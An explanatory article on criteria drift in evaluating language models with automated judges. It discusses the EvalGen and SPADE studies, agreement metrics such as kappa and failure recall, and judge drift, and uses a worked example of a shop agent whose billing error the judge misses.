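# Criteria drift and the failures that automated judges miss

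## How language models are graded by other language models

Criteria drift is a change in people's idea of a good output caused by looking at outputs. Someone grading a chatbot's answers against two or three requirements may find an answer that meets them all and is still plainly bad, and may then add a requirement or reinterpret an existing one. Automated judges, which are language models that developers prompt or train to score the output of other models, now do much of the grading. Criteria drift is a bigger problem for them than for human graders because they work from the criteria in their instructions. An automated judge can agree closely with people on those criteria and still miss a failure that nobody wrote down.

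An online kitchenware shop might use an AI agent to handle its orders. An agent is a language model that can act as well as write. This one calls the shop's software to look up stock, edit the customer's basket and take payment. Its developers decide to judge it on two requirements, that it is polite and that it answers the customer's question. A customer with a kettle and a toaster in the basket removes the toaster and asks when the kettle will arrive. The agent politely gives the correct delivery date but charges the customer for both items.

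### Why there is no answer key

When a question has one right answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the key. For translations and summaries, which allow many good wordings, researchers long relied on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) observes that such metrics presuppose a target that can be formalised and struggle with open-ended text. For example, if the shop's reference answer is "Your kettle arrives on Thursday", then "Expect it the day after tomorrow" may be just as good but shares no words with it, while "Your kettle arrives on Tuesday" matches four words out of five and is wrong. BERTScore, a later metric, compares meanings instead of words, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that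 it too measures resemblance to a reference and does not check whether the output is true.

An agent's run is even harder to compare with an answer key, because it consists of many messages and tool calls, and several different sequences can serve the customer equally well. Ordinary code can check parts of a run. For example, a few lines could compare the amount charged with the contents of the basket at the moment of payment. That check would have caught the toaster error, but nobody had thought to look for it.

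### What a judge receives and returns

You et al. write the basic form of an automated judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged, C is any context the developers supply with it, and ŷ is the verdict. For the shop, x is the transcript, which is the full record of the run, with its messages, tool calls and results. C contains the agent's task and the rubric, which is the list of criteria with any scales and instructions for applying them. A criterion is one stated requirement that an output or an agent's behaviour passes or fails.

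In practice, all of this goes into a prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a questionnaire for documenting judges, lists the prompt's usual parts: a role, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, any reference answers, the input, and the output format. The shop might tell the model to act as a customer service reviewer, define "polite" and "answers the question" in a sentence each, include the transcript, and ask for a pass or fail on each criterion with a reason. For the toaster run, the judge returns two passes because the agent was friendly and gave the delivery date. Both verdicts are correct, but neither criterion covers the fact that the customer paid for a toaster.

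Other judges return a score on a scale, or a preference between two answers to the same question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for a single overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Some rubrics cover only the final output, and others cover the steps that led to it. An overall grade is a good or bad verdict on the whole output that doesn't refer to any particular criterion.

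Rubrics can also be very long. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, nearly ten for each. Even a list that long contains only what its writers thought of, so the questionnaire by Chehbouni and colleagues includes a question about what the criteria miss.

A judge may pass a bad run because a criterion is missing or because evidence is missing. As You and colleagues stress, the text that an ordinary judge receives doesn't include database records, files or live web pages. If the payment system's reply in the shop's transcript reads only "order placed", the judge can't discover the charge for the toaster from the transcript. Their survey covers a newer kind of judge that can run tools and queries before it returns a verdict. Such a judge could look up the order, but it would still need a reason to, and the criteria "polite"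 and "answers the question" don't provide one.

### The spread of automated judges

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a study of 3,334 papers from four conferences, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 1% of papers on text generation used an automated judge before 2023. The best-known early support for the practice came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave six models the 80 two-turn questions in the MT-Bench set and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better of two answers. They then compared the roughly 3,000 votes with the choices of GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's strongest model. On the first turn, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Zheng and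 colleagues acknowledged that these overall preferences merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure, and that they had largely neglected safety. By 2025, automated judges appeared in 46% of the papers that Yang and colleagues counted, and human evaluation in 43%. In June 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes, in *Reliability without Validity*, called the judge the dominant way of evaluating language models.

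Companies that run agents have also adopted model judges, though people have a larger role there. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 31 deployed systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, 52% used a model as judge and 74% used human checks. Every team interviewed for the study that used a judge also had people review the cases where the judge's confidence was low and a random sample of the rest. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, put the shares at 53% for judges and 60% for human review in its late 2025 survey, *State of Agent Engineering*.

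### Checking a judge against people

To check an automated judge, people usually label a sample of outputs, the judge labels the same sample, and someone compares the two sets. If agreement passes a chosen threshold, the judge commonly replaces the people from then on, a practice that *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes and criticises. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare paperwork, a judge scores 521 subtasks, 30.7% of the total. To test the judge, the researchers drew 30 subtasks that it had passed and 30 that it had failed, and had two people review each one without seeing its verdicts. Of the 120 human reviews, 112 (93.3%) matched the judge's verdicts.

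Many researchers don't check automated judges against human ratings. Yang and colleagues found an explicit comparison in only 16% of papers in 2025. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), which surveys a narrower literature on how well models estimate their own uncertainty, found such a comparison in 14 of the 61 papers that used automated judges of correctness.

A comparison can reveal different things depending on which number is used to summarize it. Suppose the shop's developers carefully read 200 transcripts, give each an overall grade, and find ten bad runs. Their judge, which fails a run if it breaks either written criterion, fails four.

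| | Judge: fail | Judge: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: fail** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **People: pass** | 2 | 188 | 190 |
| **Total** | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and people give the same verdict. Here it is (2 + 188) / 200, or 95%. A judge that passed every transcript unread would get the same seemingly excellent score, because it would agree with people on the 190 good runs.

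Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if judge and people each kept their own rates of passing and failing but handed out their verdicts at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

People fail 5% of the runs and the judge fails 2%. By chance, they would both fail a run with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so pₑ is 0.932. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything would score 0. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a guide for practitioners, classifies values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair.

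Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is far more common than the other. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, one judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 90.8% of 997 responses, with a kappa of 0.857. Kappa stays close to the raw figure because the implied chance agreement is only about 36%, compared with 93% in the shop. Norman and colleagues complain that researchers still usually validate judges by raw agreement, which overstates how well a judge can tell good outputs from bad.

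Kappa still combines two kinds of error in one figure, and a developer who wants to catch bad runs needs to measure them separately. Failure recall is the share of the failures found by careful human review that the judge also flags, here 2 / 10, or 20%. The false failure rate is the share of outputs people consider good that the judge fails, here 2 / 190, or about 1%. This judge rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses four in five bad runs. The practitioners' guide reports a similar real case from an earlier generation of models, in which GPT-3.5 recognised more than 95% of the summaries that were faithful to their source but only 30 to 60% of the unfaithful ones.

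The shop's failure recall is based on only ten failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A sample split evenly between the judge's passes and fails, like the one in *HealthAdminBench*, contains more failures, but it must be reweighted to match the full set's proportions before it can be used to estimate failure recall. The guide also equates the false failure rate with one minus precision, which is the share of the judge's fail verdicts that are wrong. In the table, that share is 2 / 4, or 50%, while the false failure rate is 1%.

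The standard the human labellers had in mind matters most. The developers gave overall grades, so they failed the toaster run, which is one of the eight runs in the top row that the judge passed. If they had applied only the two written criteria, they would have passed it too, and it would have counted as an agreement. If all eight misses were of this kind, raw agreement would rise to 99% and failure recall to 100%, even though the judge would be the same and the customers just as angry.

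Papers in this literature use the word "coverage" for different quantities. In the EvalGen study, which named criteria drift, coverage means the share of bad outputs that a set of checks marks as failing, which is failure recall. El Filali and Bedar use it loosely for the breadth of a test suite, and Chen and colleagues write of coverage gaps when a rubric omits points that experts raise in their comments. Separate names avoid the confusion. Evidence coverage is the share of criteria for which a transcript contains enough evidence to decide pass or fail. Feedback coverage is the share of the points people raise in free comments that a set of criteria captures with the right verdict. Rubric recall is the share of an expert's criteria that a generated rubric also contains.

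### Criteria drift and judge drift

These figures describe one judge and one set of human labels at one moment, and either can change. Criteria drift changes the standard behind the human labels. After reading the toaster transcript, a developer may add a criterion, "charges only for what is in the basket", or may decide that "answers the question" should include doing what the customer asked. Labels from the week before then reflect a standard the developer no longer holds.

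Judge drift is a change in a judge's scores caused by a change in its model or prompt, while the intended criteria stay the same. These changes can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of research proposals, keeping the prompts and score threshold fixed. After the switch, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rated the same papers and were told to accept roughly the top 30%. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it examined altered the severity of essay scores, but in no consistent direction, so a developer cannot simply apply a known correction after each update.

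A judge's labels can change even when its developers change nothing. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a judge built on Google's Gemini labeled the same answers differently in two rounds of scoring. The program that passed prompts to the model had updated itself and begun putting about 520 extra tokens, or word fragments, before each prompt, which probably caused the change.

It can be hard to tell which of the two kinds of drift an edit to a rubric has caused. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes rewordings that kept the same criteria and passed the standard checks, but lowered a judge's accuracy on the outputs that mattered by up to 27.9%. This is judge drift, because the intended standard did not change, but a team that has just revised its rubric could easily mistake the new scores for the effect of better criteria.

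Having the judge rescore a fixed set of old outputs helps to distinguish the two. If the verdicts differ from the earlier ones by more than the judge's ordinary variation from run to run, something in the judge has changed. Criteria drift does not cause such a difference. An unchanged judge gives the toaster transcript the same two passes as before, and only the developers' own label is different.

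## How grading outputs changes the criteria

When people label data, their idea of a category can shift as they work, which makes their labels inconsistent. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, which studied people who label examples to train a classifier, for instance by marking emails as spam. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) described a similar change in people who grade the outputs of language models, and named it criteria drift. They saw it in nine developers who were trying out EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built to help people write automatic checks and compare the checks with their own grades.

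### How EvalGen builds a set of checks

EvalGen is an extension of ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. A developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs, and wants checks that fail the bad outputs and pass the good ones. Each check is an assertion, a function that takes one output and returns pass or fail. Some assertions are ordinary code, such as a word count. Others are prompts to a language model, so each is an automated judge with a single criterion.

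The developer can begin by having GPT-4 read the prompt and suggest criteria, by writing criteria by hand, or by grading at least five outputs before seeing any criteria. In each case, the developer can reword, delete and add criteria, and decide whether code or a model should check each one.

GPT-4 then writes one or more candidate assertions for each criterion. Writing several makes it more likely that at least one will match what the developer meant. EvalGen runs each candidate on the whole batch and discards any that crash. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs one by one with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

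These are overall grades, so they give limited information about any one criterion. A thumbs up counts as a pass on every criterion, and any candidate that fails that output moves down the ranking. A thumbs down means only that the output has some problem, possibly one that isn't on the list of criteria. In the October 2024 version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues add that users could also explain a thumbs down in writing.

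When the developer stops grading, for each criterion EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, leaving out any that fail too many good outputs. A final screen, the report card, compares the chosen set with the grades. The developer can then run the set on every output, including ungraded ones.

Since a developer may grade only 16 outputs out of 100, it matters which 16. Shankar and colleagues rank the outputs by how likely they are to be bad. Their reasoning is that a fail means more when it comes from an assertion that passes most outputs than from one that fails nearly everything. They call an assertion's pass rate its selectivity, and they print the score of an output e as

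σ(e) = Σ selectivity(f) × f(e)

where the sum runs over all assertions f, and f(e) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The formula conflicts with their own description, in which a score of 0 means that no assertion failed the output. Take two assertions with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.4. An output that passes both should score 0, but the printed formula gives 1.3. Replacing f(e) with 1 − f(e) produces the scores that the text describes. Even if the software contained the same slip, it would hardly have mattered, because the slip exactly reverses the ranking and EvalGen picks alternately from the top and the bottom. In the researchers' trials, this way of picking gave better-matched assertions than picking at random, which produced very uneven results.

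### Measuring how well the checks match the grades

Let yᵢ be the developer's grade for output eᵢ, with 0 for bad and 1 for good, and let F be a set of assertions. The set fails an output if at least one of its assertions does. EvalGen calculates two rates:

Coverage(F) = (outputs with yᵢ = 0 that F fails) / (all outputs with yᵢ = 0)

FFR(F) = (outputs with yᵢ = 1 that F fails) / (all outputs with yᵢ = 1)

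Coverage is failure recall under another name, and FFR is the false failure rate. Alignment combines them as the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

Alignment(F) = 2 × Coverage(F) × (1 − FFR(F)) / (Coverage(F) + (1 − FFR(F)))

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a set that misses most failures scores low even if it rarely raises a false alarm. A set that passes everything or fails everything scores 0. The kitchenware shop's judge, with a failure recall of 20% and a false failure rate of about 1%, would have an alignment of 33%, although its raw agreement with people was 95%.

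The published version of the paper calls alignment the F1 score, which is not quite right, because alignment combines recall with one minus the false failure rate, while F1 combines recall with precision.

EvalGen uses the same formula to choose among candidate checks for a single criterion, which can favour the wrong one. Suppose a developer has graded 30 medical summaries and marked ten as bad, two because they are too long and eight because they include the patient's name. A correct length check fails only the two long summaries, so its recall is 20%, its false failure rate is 0% and its alignment is 33%. Another length check, whose limit is far too low, happens to fail five of the bad summaries and two of the 20 good ones. Its alignment is 64%, so EvalGen would keep it. Grading each criterion separately would prevent this, and four of the nine developers in the study asked to do so.

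### The offline test against SPADE

Before the user study, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system that some of them had helped to build. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, had noticed that successive versions of a prompt record what developers care about. In their example, a film service has a model write notes that recommend films to its users. The developer might see a note that mentions a user's race and add an instruction not to do that. SPADE compares each version of the prompt with the previous one and has GPT-4 turn the changes into criteria, and then into assertions. A vague instruction can produce several assertions. For "concise", GPT-4 might write a limit of three sentences, a limit of 25 words, and a question for a model to answer.

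A few prompt edits can yield more than 50 assertions, many of them redundant or wrong. From the full set of candidates, SPADE picks the smallest subset F′ that meets two conditions on a sample of outputs the developer has labelled:

minimise |F′| subject to Coverage(F′) ≥ α and FFR(F′) ≤ τ

This is an integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve at this size. The conditions apply to the whole subset because false alarms accumulate. Three assertions that each fail 10% of good outputs may together fail from 10% to 30% of them.

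The method has a weakness that also affects anyone who checks a judge against a small sample. If every labelled film note is under 200 words, a useful length check catches nothing in the sample, and the optimiser drops it. Shankar, Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty for leaving out an assertion unless the selected assertions would already catch the same failures. On nine real tasks, with about 75 labelled outputs each, this version used 14% fewer assertions than simpler methods and had a 21% lower false failure rate.

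SPADE can recover only criteria that a developer has already put into a prompt. But the prompt histories it relies on suggest that criteria were changing before the term "criteria drift" existed. The 19 real pipelines the researchers examined had three to 11 prompt versions each, and about 65% of the changes they classified concerned the content of the task rather than its format. The histories don't record why developers made each edit, so some of those changes may not have come from reading outputs.

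To compare EvalGen with SPADE, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce outputs for two tasks. The medical task was to summarise 84 doctor-patient conversations under six headings without revealing personal information. The product task was to describe 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews without mentioning weaknesses. Two of the researchers graded every output, and SPADE received all the grades. For EvalGen, the researchers acted as the user, choosing three criteria for the medical task and four for the product task, and supplied 16 grades for each task.

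| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad outputs** | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| **Assertions** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Failure recall (coverage)** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| **False failure rate** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| **Alignment** | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product task, EvalGen did better than SPADE with fewer than half as many assertions. Its alignment was 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or 66%. One of SPADE's assertions was code that looked for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". For the same purpose, EvalGen selected a prompt that asked a model whether the description was entirely positive. Both systems had a high rate of false alarms because the researchers had to raise the permitted false failure rate from 10% to 40% before SPADE could find a workable set of assertions,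 and they then gave EvalGen the same limit. At a false failure rate of 39%, the checks reject about 20 of the 51 good descriptions, which is too many for most companies to use them to screen what customers see.

On the medical task, EvalGen's only advantage was that it needed three assertions instead of five. EvalGen's alignment is 2 × 0.33 × 0.90 / (0.33 + 0.90), or 48%. A recall of 0.33 means that the assertions caught nine of the 27 bad summaries and missed the other 18. A developer who saw only the false failure rate of 10% would think the checks were working well.

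Tossing a coin for each summary would on average catch half of the bad ones and fail half of the good ones, for an alignment of 50%. The medical assertions also have an alignment near 50%, but they do better than a coin toss because they fail bad summaries at more than three times the rate of good ones. Alignment, unlike Cohen's kappa, doesn't correct for chance, so readers need both failure rates to interpret a figure near 50%.

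The paper doesn't break down the 18 missed summaries. Personal information was a common fault in the medical outputs, and the researchers had included a criterion against it, so some of the misses may come from an assertion that applied a written criterion badly. Others may have broken a standard that the graders held but hadn't listed. A better judge would help with the first problem, but someone would have to notice the unlisted standard to fix the second.

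EvalGen may also have had an advantage in the comparison that had little to do with its software. The researchers who chose its criteria were on the team that graded the outputs, so they may have known what tended to go wrong. Shankar and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check to make sure that flaws in the software wouldn't explain what happened in the user study.

### Nine developers and 100 tweets

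Shankar and colleagues recruited the developers through a Twitter post calling for people interested in "who validates the validators". They took the first nine who had built products or internal systems with language models. The group included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. The paper calls them P1 to P9.

In a video call, each developer received 100 tweets and a prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet and describe each one in a sentence. The entities had to be ones that could appear in a source like Wikipedia, and hashtags did not count. The developers had up to 40 minutes to make a set of assertions they liked, thinking aloud as they worked. Three of them changed the prompt first, including one who switched the task to judging the tweets' sentiment. A short interview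 followed the session.

Only P4 and P9 graded outputs before selecting criteria. They graded five to ten outputs and marked two to four as bad. Six others went straight to GPT-4's suggestions, and one wrote a single criterion before asking for suggestions. P9 started with grading because it seemed to need the least thought, but later decided it was the right way to begin because it brought up rules that weren't in the prompt. P2 regretted starting from suggestions and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first.

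Eight of the nine developers were still pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. P7 at first disliked getting seven criteria, then deleted a few and found nothing to add. Most developers removed some suggestions and added one or two of their own. So the later drift changed lists that were already fairly good.

At the end, each developer rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the ratings alongside what the researchers observed in each session.

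| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | P9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating** | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Graded before choosing criteria** | | | | yes | | | | | yes |
| **Sounded unsure while grading** | | yes | | | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| **Listed for criteria drift** | | yes | | | yes | yes | | yes | yes |

The ratings average 3.8, just below the middle of the scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria, citing remarks like "I guess" and "sure" during grading. The ratings only partly fit that explanation. P7 and P8 sounded unsure and gave the two lowest scores, but P2, P5 and P9 also sounded unsure and each gave a 5.

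The developers also looked for different things when they checked the assertions on all 100 outputs. A table showed the results, with a row for each output and a column for each assertion. Only one person went through it row by row, which is how to find bad outputs that passed every assertion. Everyone else went down the columns and looked at the outputs that an assertion had failed, which reveals false alarms but not misses. In the medical task, someone checking this way would have looked at all the wrongly failed summaries but none of the 18 bad ones that passed.

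### Adding criteria and reinterpreting them

Shankar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of criteria drift. People add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, or they reinterpret a criterion already on the list. Shankar and colleagues report both kinds in the same five people (P2, P5, P6, P8 and P9).

EvalGen made adding criteria awkward. Someone who noticed a new fault while grading couldn't go back to the list, and had to wait for the remaining assertions to run, go past the report card and start again. Three of the nine participants reopened the tool for another round, and more than half said they would have liked to do more if they'd had time.

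Reinterpretation is harder to notice, because the wording of the criterion may stay the same. P2 and P8 both had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first, they marked an output as bad if even one entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied in this respect, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. In this case, the drift lowered the standard to fit what the model tended to produce.

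Such a change can make EvalGen's figures misleading. In an invented example, P2 grades 20 outputs and changes their mind after the tenth. In each group of ten, three outputs contain one entity that isn't a proper noun, and the outputs have no other faults. P2 marks the first three as bad and the later three as good. An assertion that requires every entity to be a proper noun fails all six. It catches all three outputs with bad grades and wrongly fails three of the 17 with good grades, so its false failure rate is 18% and its alignment is 90%. An assertion that requires only most entities to be proper nouns passes every output, so it catches none of the three with bad grades and its alignment is 0%. EvalGen would keep the strict assertion and report 90% alignment for a rule that P2 no longer agrees with. P2 could prevent this by revising the early grades, which EvalGen allowed and several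 developers said they needed to do.

P8 dealt with the conflict in the opposite way, twice giving a bad grade to an output that seemed fine to P8, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Annotation projects usually encourage consistency, but here it made the tool match its assertions to a standard that P8 had given up. It also hid the change in P8's criteria, which is known only because P8 was thinking aloud.

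Participants disagreed about the instruction on hashtags more than its wording would suggest. P7 noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag symbol, as in #justdoit, while others dropped it, as in "Nike" for #Nike. P7 began to wonder whether an entity taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." P5 was also unsure, and later decided that "Nike" shouldn't appear at all if it came from a hashtag. P9 wanted "Nike" in the output, without the symbol.

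P5 and P9 received the same assertion, a line of code that looks for the # character, but it matched only P9's grades. More grading wouldn't have helped P5, because EvalGen could only choose among the candidates GPT-4 had written, and these were all based on the same interpretation of the criterion. The published version of the paper adds a case in which nobody had written a criterion. One developer preferred "Nike" to "Nike Shoes" as the extracted entity, while another was happy with "Nike Shoes". An automated judge would have no basis for choosing between these preferences.

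P7's case also shows that the count of five is approximate. The paper gives it as an example of reinterpretation but doesn't list P7 among the five people who showed that kind of drift. The researchers identified themes by coding their notes and transcripts, and they report no measure of agreement between coders. It is safer to say that about half of the developers visibly changed their criteria than to treat five in nine as a rate.

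### Grading needs criteria, and criteria come from grading

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in grading outputs. A person needs some idea of what makes an output good or bad in order to grade it, but part of that idea forms only during grading, when the person has to explain what is wrong with the bad outputs.

People can start grading despite this circle because a rough standard is enough for the first grades. P4 and P9 graded before they had selected any criteria. But the first and last grades in a session may then rest on different standards, in which case a list of criteria written at either end of the session won't explain all the grades. EvalGen's alignment score treats all the grades as if they came from one fixed standard, and so does any comparison between an automated judge and a set of human labels.

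Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging" of the outputs, but their sessions can't establish a claim that strong. About half of a small group of participants failed to settle on criteria in advance, and the tool encouraged most of the group to start from suggestions. *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, an essay that urges AI engineers to examine their data before they settle on labels, goes further and describes criteria drift as validated by the study. The study provides good evidence that criteria drift exists, but very little about how common it is.

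Changing a criterion is better evidence than adding one that some criteria depend on the outputs. Someone who adds a criterion may have held the same standard all along and not thought of that failure. The shop's developers would surely have objected to charging a customer for a toaster that wasn't in the basket if anyone had asked them beforehand. With enough imagination, or a long enough list of suggestions from a model, they could have written the criterion without reading a transcript. The proper noun case is harder to explain this way. P2 and P8 had already answered the question, and they changed their answer because of what the model produced. If another model had extracted only proper nouns, they might have kept the strict rule. However, this evidence comes from only two people.

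### What the sessions leave open

The study had no control group that spent 40 minutes refining criteria without grading, so it can't separate the effect of grading outputs from the effect of thinking about the task for longer. Six of the nine participants also began with criteria that GPT-4 had suggested, so they may have been correcting GPT-4's suggestions as much as their own idea of a good output.

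Some drift could also have gone unnoticed. The developers typically looked over the table of 100 outputs before they opened EvalGen, so the outputs may have shaped even their first criteria. A study that asked people to write down their criteria before they saw any outputs might find larger changes.

Later studies have measured how human judgement changes when the items being judged stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a set of control ideas to separate changes in the raters from changes in the ideas they rated. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored some proposals after about three months and gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, though every change was a single point and some of the variation may be noise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on fixed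 versions of chatbots and found that people's absolute verdicts drifted while their comparisons between models stayed stable. These studies make it more plausible that standards move. However, they track change over time, and none isolates how a single surprising output affects the person grading it, which is what Shankar and colleagues observed in their sessions.

The 2024 study also used old models. GPT-3.5-Turbo made the mistakes that the developers reacted to, and GPT-4 suggested the criteria and wrote the assertions. Current models would write better code and probably suggest more criteria in advance, so the figures for EvalGen and SPADE are weak evidence of what such tools can do today. A better model would still have to guess, however, whether its user preferred "Nike" or "Nike Shoes".

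The researchers chose tweets partly because a whole tweet fits on the screen without scrolling. An agent's transcript can run to many pages, and finding unwritten criteria in one takes other methods. The sessions also ended before anyone put the assertions into use. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but none of the developers graded outputs from real users or saw what happened to their assertions when the model or the prompt changed. During the session, P9 asked how to maintain the checks over time and whether that would mean running the entire process again.

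## Whether changed criteria are better criteria

Two of the developers who tried EvalGen relaxed a criterion that all entities be proper nouns, requiring only that most of them be. At least three explanations fit this change, and they have different implications for whether the new criterion is better.

The developers may have discovered that they had always wanted a list that a reader would find useful. If so, "all" was careless wording, since a stray common noun does little harm to such a list. Or they may never have considered how many exceptions to tolerate, and formed a preference only when they saw the mixed outputs. They may also have relaxed the rule because so many of the model's outputs broke it, even though they would still have preferred proper nouns throughout.

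Discovery improves a criterion, because the new version is closer to what the person wanted. Construction makes a criterion more definite, but a different choice might have been just as good. Accommodation usually makes the model look better without making its outputs more useful. It doesn't always lower the standard, since a grader may also start to require a feature only because the outputs have it.

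### What each explanation predicts

Three tests could help tell these explanations apart. The same person could regrade the old outputs or grade new outputs from a different model, or other people could consider the criterion.

| | Regrading old outputs | Fresh outputs from another model | Other graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | Grades change once to fit the new criterion, then stay the same | The new criterion still matches the person's overall grades | People with the same needs accept the criterion without having seen the outputs |
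| **Construction** | Grades vary with the order and wording of the questions until the person writes the decision down | The decision holds if the person remembers it, but other first outputs could have led to another decision | Equally competent people make different choices |
| **Accommodation** | Early grades move towards what the model usually produces | A better model brings the old standard back | People who saw the same outputs shift the same way, and people who didn't see them keep the old standard |

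If two developers made the same change in the test with other graders, that would not by itself show that they had found something real. Both had been reading GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers about the same tweets, so accommodation would also have moved them in the same direction. Shankar and colleagues didn't run any of these tests, and their sessions don't show which explanation is right.

In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. A fixed preference can't easily produce both answers, so psychologists concluded that people often construct a preference in response to the question. Someone grading a chatbot could likewise score a long answer above a short one when reading each alone, then choose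 the short one when comparing them side by side.

If graders construct some of their criteria, disagreement between them needn't mean that anyone was careless. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue in *Revolt* that complete labelling guidelines are often impractical to write, even for concepts that seem simple. People then fill the gaps differently, and the usual remedy of screening out poor workers can reject honest ones.

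### Telling a changed standard from inconsistency

People also give different answers to the same question without changing their criteria, because they get tired, misread something or hesitate over a borderline case. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, a developer who regraded 16 outputs would change about four grades even if their criteria stayed the same.

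The direction of the changes can help separate drift from ordinary inconsistency. In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reports research on concept evolution with Kulesza and colleagues, in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label, so about 37 labels changed per expert. If these were all slips, roughly as many labels would go from yes to no as from no to yes. A split of 30 to 7, for example, would suggest that the person's idea of the category had shifted. The imbalance was statistically significant for six of the nine experts.

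This is good evidence that people's standards change even when they have no language model to make allowances for, which favours discovery or construction as the explanation. It doesn't show whether the second set of labels was better.

The researchers' remedy was structured labelling, which lets people sort items into groups within a category. Someone labelling pictures of cats can put cat posters in a named group and later move the whole group from "cat" to "not cat". An assisted version also recommends groups and shows similar items. According to Amershi, people who used structured labelling revised their labels more but were still more consistent. This fits the idea that many labels depend on small decisions, such as whether a poster counts, which people have to make once and then remember. But people can also apply a bad decision consistently, so consistency alone doesn't show that the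 revised labels were better.

Research on observer drift, by contrast, started from the assumption that any departure from the code is an error, because trained observers in behavioural studies use a fixed code to record what people do. *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimental Influence on Observer Reliability* describes a laboratory experiment in which reliability fell sharply when observers moved from training to collecting data, whether they expected no checks, random checks or spot checks. In the spot-check group, reliability was higher on the days of the checks than just before and after them. These observers apparently still knew the code but applied it less carefully when nobody was checking.

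Carelessness of this kind could be mistaken for criteria drift. A tired grader who stops looking for common nouns will pass more outputs, just like a grader who has decided to tolerate them. If the grader returns to the old standard after a rest or a reminder, the criterion never changed. Agreement between graders doesn't rule out carelessness. Behaviorist Book Club's *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, a summary of a 1977 review by Alan Kazdin, warns that observer drift can make agreement misleadingly high, as would happen if observers drifted together.

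### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

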